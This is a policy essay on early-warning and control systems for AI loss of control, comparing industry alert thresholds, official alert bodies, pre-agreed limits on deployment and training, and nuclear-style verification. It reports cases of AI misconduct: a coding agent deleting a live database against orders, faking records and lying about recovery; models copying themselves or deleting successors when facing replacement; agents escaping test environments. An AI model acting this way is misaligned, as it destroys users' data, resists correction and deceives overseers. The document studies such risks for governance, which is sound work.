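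The levels leave a lot to judgement, as one of the paper's own cases shows. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count three indicators in this case: deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case also involved concealment and measurable harm, which, like the presence of three indicators, are among the criteria for Level 4. But it was an isolated incident, which points to Level 2, and the agent's false claim only delayed the recovery, so the case falls below Level 4 on Verma's test of reversibility. The table does not specify whether a case has to meet all the criteria for a level or just one.

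Experiments are also hard to classify. In one set of tests, several models that expected their developers to replace them sometimes tried to copy themselves to another server or delete the successor model. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues label this as both scheming and self-preservation. Finding two indicators in one system suggests Level 3, but the behavior was confined to the laboratory, which suggests Level 1. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks a real company fits neither description well, because it starts in a controlled environment and does its damage outside.

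The scale does not define words such as "widespread" and "sporadic" numerically. It also has no time limit, so it is unclear whether an incident from 2025 should still count in 2027, or how the level would ever come down. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not name a body to set the level or say what it is today. A company, a regulator and a worried researcher could therefore assign three different levels based on the same evidence.

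The scale's looseness matters less if its purpose is to give people a common vocabulary. Officials setting a terrorism threat level also have to use judgement. But a scale this loose would be a poor trigger for expensive measures such as halting a company's work, because the company could reasonably dispute the reading.

The paper also acknowledges that control could fail in ways nobody has listed, and that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use. AI systems also act faster than people can respond, so a warning may come too late to contain them. For these reasons, the experts consulted for the paper wanted continuous monitoring of models in use as well as tests before release.

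Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless think that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a national security priority. Someone can accept that argument for collecting warnings without believing catastrophe is likely, because monitoring costs far less than most other precautions. They also expect control to be lost gradually, which would produce warning signs to collect. A scale that rises one step at a time would help much less if control can fail suddenly.

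### Alert levels set by developers

The seven indicators concern how a model behaves. Developers also measure what it can do, including what it could help a malicious user do. A model that can plan a cyberattack may follow instructions perfectly, in which case the danger comes from its user.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among the common elements of twelve developers' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A threshold by itself gives little warning, because the dangerous ability already exists by the time a test shows that a model has crossed it. To gain time, a company needs a second, lower threshold that a model would reach first.

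Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has had this idea in its rules from the start. When it introduced them, Google DeepMind (2024) said it would run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dates from April. It works in four steps:

1. The company identifies the main ways in which a model could lead to severe harm. It then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need. It has such levels for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, for harmful manipulation and for the automation of AI research.
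2. Below each critical level it sets an alert threshold. This should flag that a model may reach the critical level before the company next carries out a full assessment. The threshold can draw on test results, expert judgement and other information.
3. It carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version if that version has become more capable in a way that could undermine the case for calling it safe.
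4. If a model reaches the alert threshold, the company works out how close it is to the critical level, consults outside experts "as needed" and draws up a response plan.

The company calls the gap between the two lines a safety buffer. Its proper size depends on how fast models improve, how often the company tests them and how long it needs to prepare protections. With steady progress:

alert threshold = critical level − monthly progress × (months between tests + months needed to prepare)

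Suppose a critical level corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 3 points a month, the company tests every four months, and it needs two months to prepare. The alert threshold should then be 80 − 3 × (4 + 2), or 62. A model that scores 61 doesn't set off the alert, but it will score 73 at the next test, which leaves the company a little over two months to prepare. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the same model will pass the critical level before the next test, when it will score 85.

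Google DeepMind's rules address this problem by letting the company test more often or move the alert threshold if faster progress makes the buffer too small. But no formula covers a sudden jump between one generation of models and the next, which is a good reason to test new models before release, regardless of the testing schedule.

Tests can also understate what a model will do for other people, who may connect it to better tools or let it run longer than the testers did. Google DeepMind tries to reproduce these conditions in its evaluations, except for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. In that area it may also use its own speed of progress as evidence, so a sharp acceleration inside the company could be a warning sign.

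The April version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked capability levels", which catch significant but less extreme risks at a lower level of ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the update, welcomes the change but criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

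That criticism applies to the alert itself. If a model crosses the alert threshold but the company thinks the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, its response plan may include updating the threshold. This can be reasonable, because a test may turn out to be too easy and an alarm that goes off too soon wastes time. But the company also wants to release the model, which gives it a reason to judge the alarm premature.

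### The warning from Gemini

Google has used this design for its recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's document. Google introduced a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October.

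*Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the central finding that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the first critical levels for cyberattacks and for help with biological weapons. Google also could not rule out that the model was approaching a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns the ability to undermine or evade human oversight. This test overlaps with the Institute for Security and Technology's concern about scheming, but it measures whether a model could evade oversight, whereas the institute's indicator requires evidence that one has tried.

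Google said it had added safeguards in response. It later released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Argon, first to vetted cybersecurity defenders because of its cyber abilities, with paying customers and then the wider public to follow, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The alert thus came before the restricted release, as it should in an early-warning system. It is hard to say how much the alert contributed to the restriction, because The Indian Express reports that Google also wanted to avoid the kind of dispute with the American government that Anthropic had been through.

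Google's cautious wording is difficult to use as a public warning, because "cannot rule out" approaching a level could describe a model just below the line or one well short of it that Google had trouble testing. Thezvi complains that the report often gives scores without enough information to interpret them. He also sees all the leading developers moving towards overall judgements based on many tests. In his view, this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to look safe. He thinks the three main companies' practical decisions have been reasonable so far, but that none of them is willing to commit to anything.

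### Official bodies that can raise an alarm

Another weakness of company alarms is that each developer sees mainly its own models. An official body could compare warning signs from several companies and would have no product to sell.

The EU has created an early-warning system for AI. Its AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union, or that a model meets the conditions for the Act's "systemic risk" category, which brings heavier duties for the developer. The alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and identify a contact at the company.

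Once the panel issues an alert, the Commission can ask the company for documents and evaluate the model itself. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can ask the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The panel has none of these powers, and its alert doesn't oblige the Commission to use them.

How early the panel can warn of a danger depends on what its members can find out. They can read published research, study models already on sale and gather information on their own initiative. They can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer when they need it for their work. But they have to suspect a problem before they know what to ask for, and outsiders have few reasons to suspect one in a model that is still inside a company. The panel is therefore better placed to notice a danger that developers have missed or played down in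 a released model than to catch one during training.

In the United States, companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review a model's cyber abilities before release, according to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The administration did not plan to publish the details of this arrangement. The review covers one kind of danger in one model at a time, so nobody has the job of connecting its results with an odd incident at another company.

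Easterly proposes a council where technical leaders from the frontier AI companies would meet every week with the government's top intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered abilities, including those of open-weight models (which anyone can download) and of models from China and elsewhere. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signs is, and what the government should do now if it is true.

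Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the main gaps in knowledge and practical steps to reduce the risk. It would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next. That official could order more government testing or an emergency response, or brief the president on the gravest risks.

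Easterly says this would not require a new agency or law. As head of the cybersecurity agency, she set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials share threat information and plan defences. She admits it was imperfect but says it proved that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government brings them together for a purpose. She thinks it lacked a regular rhythm and real consequences, so she designed the council to have both.

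The council would have a serious advantage over the EU panel because the people who run the tests would take part. But without a law to compel them, companies could stay away or withhold their most embarrassing results, and the government might not know what it had missed. The weekly question would also produce 52 assessments a year, each describing the most dangerous plausible scenario. If most of the scenarios turned out to be wrong, the official who receives the assessments might start to skim them. Setting out the evidence against each scenario, as Easterly proposes, would help, and so would a record of which earlier scenarios had come true.

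China's leaders have also called for warning systems. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping urged countries to put in place laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's text. China's ambassador to the UN had already asked for risk warning and response mechanisms in 2023, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi's list closely follows the phases of China's emergency law, from monitoring and warning to response. He did not say who would watch for the signs, what would count as one or whether China would share its alerts with other countries.

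### Who sees the signal and who must act

The split between expertise and authority that complicates a US-China channel also complicates early warning. Xiao (2026) calls it the "expertise-authority gap" in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Warning designs differ in how they address this gap.

| Design | Who sees the signal | How early | Who must be persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
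| Institute for Security and Technology's levels | Anyone who follows research findings and incident records | After a behaviour has appeared in a test or in use | Companies and officials, none of whom has a set duty to respond |
| Google DeepMind's alert thresholds | The company's own testers | Before a model reaches a critical level, and usually before release | The company's own leadership |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts, partly through information from developers | Mostly after release | The European Commission |
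| Easterly's proposed council | Company technical leaders and security officials | Within about a week of a member learning of the sign | One senior White House official |

The people who see a danger first tend to have the strongest reasons to play it down. A developer's testers can spot a dangerous ability months before anyone outside, but they have to convince executives who have a release date in mind. The EU's experts have no such conflict of interest, but they learn of most dangers later. Easterly's council tries to avoid this trade-off by bringing both groups together. That would work only as long as companies were willing to share bad news about their own products.

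The designs could also support one another. Suppose one company's agent probes the limits of its test environment in March. In April, a customer of another company finds that the company's agent has opened network connections nobody asked for. In May, a university team publishes an experiment in which a third model gains permissions it was not given. Each looks like a minor fault to the people who found it. With a common list of indicators, all three would count as unauthorised resource acquisition, and a council that met every week could notice the pattern by the end of May. It could ask all the companies to check their logs for the same behaviour, and one of them might find an agent that had already escaped.

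The first two findings would probably stay inside the companies, because current incident-reporting rules do not cover such minor events. A council or panel would learn of them only if someone volunteered the information. The university team's experiment would be public, but on its own it would raise the institute's scale to Level 1 or 2 at most.

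## The case for limits agreed in advance

The weekly council in that example could ask companies to check their logs, but it could not make any of them switch an agent off. People who favour limits agreed in advance see this as the weak point of any warning system, because even when the warning works, the people who receive it then start arguing about what to do. These advocates would decide beforehand what action a warning triggers.

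A strict rule is easier to accept before a model exists, when nobody knows how much they would lose from a delay or which company will be ahead. Once a finished model has set off an alarm, the losses from stopping are clear, while people can still disagree about the danger. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) gives two examples of how long a disruptive order can take. Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the 1979 meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. At Chernobyl, the authorities took 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town. Confusion and secrecy explain some of the delay, but a rule tying evacuation to a radiation reading could have shortened it.

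A complete plan of this kind specifies what triggers it, what must then happen, who decides, and what ends it. AI companies call their own versions "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections in place. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adds safeguards as models reach set thresholds (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

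### Limits on what a system may touch

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that the science of measuring what models can do, and what they tend to do, is not yet mature enough to govern by such thresholds. It therefore proposes limits on a model's surroundings, which operators can set now. These limits cover the deployment context (where people use the system and for what), its affordances (the actions its tools and connections make possible) and its permissions (what it may do with them).

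Suppose an agent books operating theatres for a hospital. The stakes are high, and the operator should ask what else would fail if the booking system did. The agent needs to read and change a calendar but doesn't need a web browser, so the operator removes it. The agent may propose cancelling an operation, but a person has to confirm the cancellation. The operator can make all of these decisions without knowing how capable the model is.

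For a limit agreed in advance, the trigger is a request to deploy a system or give it more access, and the action is to refuse or narrow the request. The limit therefore applies well before any alarm. The escapes of 2026 suggest why acting this early matters. Anthropic alone reported four, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An environment with no route to the internet would have prevented all four, provided someone had checked that no route existed.

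Apollo Research also wants the response to match the severity of the event. From 130 earlier works it drew 12 concrete scenarios of loss of control, and compared how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to interrupt. It then defined three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the American government's threshold for a national-level event.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
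- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and ends in human extinction.

A rule that treated all three alike would either shut down systems over small faults or leave governments unprepared for the large ones.

The report says its limits will probably not hold indefinitely. Companies and governments will be under pressure to give AI systems more access and more important work, and an advanced system might manipulate its users into granting it more access. Apollo Research warns of an eventual "state of vulnerability", in which a single malfunction could set off a serious loss of control. It advises delaying that state and forgoing some deployments altogether. The pressure to expand AI use is also a reason to make the limits binding, because an operator who sets its own limits can relax them whenever they become inconvenient.

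### A national-security case before release

Ortega, who also works at Apollo Research, proposes a legal duty that would begin when a company wants to release a frontier model. The company would first write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the company might claim that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no cybersecurity training attack critical infrastructure, and support this with an experiment comparing people with and without access to the model.

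Any event that weakens one of the case's claims then counts as an incident and triggers a report. For example, if the company finds that someone is using the model for coaching on an attack against an electricity substation, it has 24 hours to tell a government agency. The agency can coordinate containment, investigate the cause with access to the model, and require every relevant company to fix the same weakness.

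Limits agreed in advance make the decision to report much easier. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, which a night-shift engineer may be unable to judge. Under Ortega's definition, the engineer checks whether the event contradicts something the company has written down. This definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to report that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

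A company could avoid reporting incidents by claiming very little. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But broad claims bring back some of the vagueness that the scheme was meant to remove, and he does not say how strong the evidence against a claim must be. His proposal also covers only models already in public use, though he says that companies could in principle write cases for internal use too. Unless they did, the scheme would not cover the agents that escaped from tests in 2026.

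### Limits on release

The American government's voluntary 30-day review of a model's cyber abilities is clearly triggered by a planned release, but it specifies hardly any action to follow. No particular test result requires a delay, and the company can decline to take part.

In an essay that month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the executive order of June 2026 as an incremental step. Turan (2026) reports in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* that he also wanted mandatory testing and a legal power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

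The government has held models back without any such law. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models and reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, note that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes. Companies cannot prepare for such restrictions if they don't know what triggers them or what would get them lifted.

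President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for companies to check themselves in four layers. They monitor their models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees all of this and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

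The dates came later, when the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the companies would form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then.

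These deadlines are for setting up oversight, and the accord specifies much less about what must happen when that oversight finds a problem. The closest it comes to a trigger for action is a promise to fix identified problems. It appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could get the same result and respond differently. Trump called the accord morally binding. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. An auditor hired this December will therefore have a harder job a year later, with no more authority unless Congress grants it.

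### Limits on training

A limit on release doesn't restrict what a model does inside the company that built it. The main worry about internal use is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted the ability to slow development but did not ask for a slowdown.

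Anthropic wants AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown that would be triggered if models begin building their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. That trigger would be hard to identify. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a middle stage in which AI does most of the work while people supervise, and thinks the industry is already in it. Supervision can shrink gradually over months, with no clear date on which it ends.

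Amodei made the trigger more definite in a second essay on 30 November. He proposed that Congress require five things of companies at or near the frontier:

1. They would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. A government agency or licensed testers would test the model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
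4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait before using it to improve later frontier models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first.
5. An agency would set thresholds of ability and the safety and security that each one demands, and block models that had the ability without the protection.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that the agency could lengthen the wait substantially and that work on alignment, security or safety would probably be exempt.

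Suppose a company finishes a much stronger model every 120 days. Waiting 60 days before using each new model to help develop its successor would keep it out of that work for half of the 120 days, and waiting 90 days would keep it out for three-quarters. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would be about 12% of the same period. The company could keep using its older models during the wait, so research would slow down but not stop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time.

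A lot depends on what "significantly more capable" means. A company could improve its models in small steps, none of them significant, and never trigger the waiting period. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a full waiting period.

Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence for limits agreed in advance, because Anthropic set the timing and length itself and can choose differently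 next time.

Some critics think the plan is far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the five principles but doubts that the reports and tests would constrain companies. He thinks a company could game a risk report if it wanted to, and says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. He also says that companies have not given their embedded evaluators all the promised access, because they still need to protect their intellectual property.

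### Limits between states

A red line is an unconditional limit. A state that accepts one promises not to do something at all, while a company that reaches a capability threshold can continue once it has the right protections. The most developed red line on AI dates from 2024, when China and the United States affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting, this also covers major military actions.

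Both governments can accept the nuclear line without much trust, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war and each would probably keep the promise even if the other broke it. The wider military promise is harder to keep. An officer who has 90 seconds to approve a machine's list of targets counts as "involved" in the decision, and in a fast-moving battle the side that skips this approval may gain an advantage. Neither understanding specifies who decides whether a party has crossed the line or what happens if it has.

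NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes the four tiers of possible agreements between states in Amodei's first essay, from September. The lowest bans the most dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons. The next requires safety assessments before release, the third limits AI's ability to improve itself, and the highest restricts the overall pace of development. Amodei thinks the lower tiers are more achievable. A state that secretly broke the upper ones could gain a decisive lead, so the others would want proof of compliance before they signed.

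On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under their proposal, AI companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind meanwhile endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Such a broad principle is easy to endorse, but governments would have to specify which acts it forbids before anyone could be said to violate it.

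| Measure | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's limits (proposed) | A request to deploy a system or widen its access | Refuse or narrow the access | The operator, unless law sets the limits |
| National-security case (proposed) | An event that weakens a claim in the case | Notice within 24 hours, containment, compulsory fixes | A government agency |
| Early government access (voluntary) | A planned release | Up to 30 days of government review | The company |
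| White House accord (voluntary) | A problem that monitors or auditors find | Fix the problem | The company and its board |
| Anthropic's own wait (voluntary) | The end of training for a model that advances the frontier | 14 days without using it to make later models more capable | The company |
| Amodei's wait (proposed) | The end of training for a significantly more capable model | 60 to 90 days without using it to improve later frontier models | Congress, then an agency |
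| Human control of nuclear use (political statement) | None | Keep a person in the decision | Each state for itself |

### A model crosses an alert level

A hypothetical case combines Google DeepMind's alert threshold, Ortega's deadline and Amodei's wait. A company finishes training a model on 1 March, under a law that imposes a 60-day wait. On the company's cyberattack test, the alert threshold is 62 and the critical level is 80. The model scores 68 on 3 March.

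The testers tell the company's head of safety and the embedded evaluators that day, and the company tells the government's testing centre by the next day. The centre does not need to warn hospitals or power companies, because the model has not left the company. If the logs showed that one of its agents had already reached a foreign network, the centre would have to warn that network's owner, and perhaps use the incident channel to Beijing.

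The company stops preparing the release. It also stops using the model to write code or design experiments for its successor, cuts the model's agents off from the internet, and withdraws their permission to change the company's training systems. The company continues to serve customers with older models. The safety team keeps working with the new model, because the team could not otherwise find out how dangerous it is.

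The wait lasts until 30 April, whatever the tests show in the meantime. After that the block continues until the centre is satisfied with the evidence. The law needs both conditions, because a company could simply sit out a fixed period, and without a fixed period it would be tempted to rush the tests. Before lifting the block, the centre asks for:

- new tests by outsiders who have better tools and more time than the first testers, to establish how far below 80 the model really is;
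- safeguards that hired attackers have failed to break in an agreed number of days;
- a review of the logs since training began, with no sign of agents exceeding their permissions;
- a successful test of the protection around the model's weights.

Two months without an incident should be treated as weak evidence of safety, because a model that hardly anyone is allowed to use has few chances to cause one. If the attackers break the safeguards on 28 April, the company repairs them and applies again. The company can appeal a refusal, but the model stays blocked during the appeal.

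The example also shows the drawback of limits agreed in advance. A score of 68 is well below 80, and the model may turn out to be harmless, but the company and the people who would have used the model have still lost two months.

### Limits in the wrong place

Whoever writes a limit in advance has to guess where the danger will begin. Hot Air says that sample legislation from Anthropic defines frontier models as those trained with 10^25 computing operations, whereas today's leading models use about 10^27. California's threshold is 10^26. If Hot Air is right, the proposed threshold would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computation used for the leading ones. A higher threshold would miss smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which may also be dangerous.

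In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should publish rough if-then commitments early and keep improving them, as they do with their products, because a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop. On this view, critics should worry less about how rigorous the first version was and more about how often a company revises its commitments and whether it resolves the questions it left open.

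Letting companies revise their limits works well for mistakes made in good faith, but it also gives a company an excuse to move a limit that has become expensive. Google DeepMind's rules, for instance, allow it to respond to an alert by updating the alert threshold. A sensible compromise would let companies and regulators revise limits on a regular schedule, but stop a company from loosening a limit while its own model exceeds it. Apollo Research's limits on access avoid part of the problem, because an operator can set them without knowing what level of ability is dangerous.

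### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning a dominant company shapes the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of many small, specialised models cannot. In August he had compared a related proposal for pre-release testing to a driving-licence office, with models queuing while China moves ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

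Amodei replies that the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies. Whether they do depends on the threshold, which is why the dispute over 10^25 matters. Very few companies would have to comply at 10^27, but Sacks has a much better case at 10^25.

His charge is also stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Audits and testing have fixed costs that are harder for a small company to bear. The 60-day wait mostly restricts the leaders, because a start-up with no frontier model has nothing to hold back, and it gives rivals some time to catch up. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose the wait, though it might accept it to get the rest of the plan.

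Choosing the auditors raises a separate conflict of interest. Hot Air alleges that the field of outside evaluators has close ties to Anthropic and its funders. Lee and Hedlin's proposal to stop companies choosing and paying their own auditors would help whether or not the allegation is fair.

### Those who do not sign

The accord binds six companies, and only morally. Amodei's law would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones. When he first called for a slowdown, China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, according to Hot Air. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If each 60-day wait delayed progress by a full 60 days, the waits for three generations of models would use up a six-month lead. The real delay would be shorter,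 because companies could keep working with their older models.

Amodei wants to protect the lead by other means, including tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against the theft of weights. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he backed three export bills, which lawmakers were trying to attach to defence legislation due by the end of the year. But these measures make agreement with Beijing less likely, and agreement is the only way to bind Chinese developers directly. An American government that wanted both the measures and an agreement would have to decide which controls it might later give up in negotiations.

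Some limits don't require the developer's agreement. A hospital can deny internet access to a Chinese model as easily as to an American one, and a government can set the same rule for every power grid operator in its territory. Such limits protect the places that adopt them from a model's mistakes, whoever built it. They offer much less protection against an attacker abroad who runs the model on his own computers and gives it full permissions.

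## The case for verification on the arms-control model

Limits on access cannot restrain a rival state that trains and runs its own models. Restraining that state requires its agreement, and a promise to hold back a valuable technology is hard to rely on when nobody can check it. Supporters of the arms-control model think states will accept burdensome limits only if each can see whether the others are keeping them, and that arms control shows how to arrange this. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) argues that AI arms control will fail without the means to check commitments, just as nuclear disarmament would.

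Suppose the United States and China each promise to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor. Both may be safer if both wait, but a country that secretly skips the wait gains a lead. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) explains that weak checks make cheating more tempting, give each side a reason to cheat first in case the other does, and make it less likely that anyone will stop the cheating in time.

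A simple calculation shows how good the checks have to be. Let G be what a state gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of catching it. Cheating does not pay when:

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter it. If the gain is three times the loss, the chance has to exceed 75%. Checks can therefore deter cheating without being perfect. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) similarly advises against worst-case thinking when designing verification. But if a government believes that a lead in AI would be decisive, it will see the gain as enormous, and even very good checks may not deter it.

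Disagreement about inspections can also narrow what a treaty covers. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) reports that in early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but not underground. Daley applies the episode to AI training runs that states declare, where two governments could just as easily fail to agree on the number of visits to data centres.

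### Nuclear safeguards

The largest system of this kind belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to make them and to accept safeguards, the agency's checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Baker puts the agency's verification budget for 2022 at about $150 million.

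Inspectors follow the uranium and plutonium because obtaining material fit for a weapon is the hardest step in making one. At a declared plant, their work resembles a strict stocktake:

1. The state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, how much is there and how the building is laid out. Inspectors compare the rooms with the plan during and after construction, so that a hidden workshop is harder to build.
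2. The operator keeps accounts. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 90 kg. It should have 450 kg left.
3. Inspectors count the containers, weigh them, check them with radiation detectors and send some samples to a laboratory. If they find only 441 kg, 9 kg is missing.
4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has entered the store. If nobody has, the last count still holds and inspectors do not need to repeat it.
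5. When the figures disagree, the agency asks the state to explain. It may also recount the stock or request wider access. If a serious doubt remains, it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

The agency has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it needs to notice the loss. The threshold it uses is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that could be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so the missing 9 kg would count. The timeliness goal sets how quickly the agency should detect a loss. The quantities and conversion times below come from the 2022 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary, and the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition. Baker (2023) gives the same intervals of one, three and twelve months for inspections.

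| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are meant to give other states some warning before a bomb is finished. The goal for pure metal serves this purpose poorly, because the agency aims to notice within a month, while a well-prepared state could make the components within ten days. Moving the material and assembling the weapon would take additional time, which narrows the gap. Baker also cites critics who think that a state could make a bomb with a half to an eighth of the official quantities, and that modern enrichment plants work too fast for the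 old intervals.

### How many containers to check

Inspectors can't measure everything precisely, so they choose containers at random. For the most sensitive material, the agency designs its sampling to give at least a 90% chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity.

Nuclear inspectors make rough measurements of many containers and careful measurements of a few, because a state could take a lot of material from a few containers or a little from many. If a store has 100 cans, each holding 2 kg of plutonium, a state that wants 8 kg could empty four of them. Inspectors would have to check 44 cans to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, but a quick weighing or a radiation reading would be enough to expose an empty can or a dummy. The state could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 cans. Inspectors who picked two cans at random would then have a 96% chance of including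 one that is short, but they would need a precise instrument to detect that 5% of its plutonium was missing.

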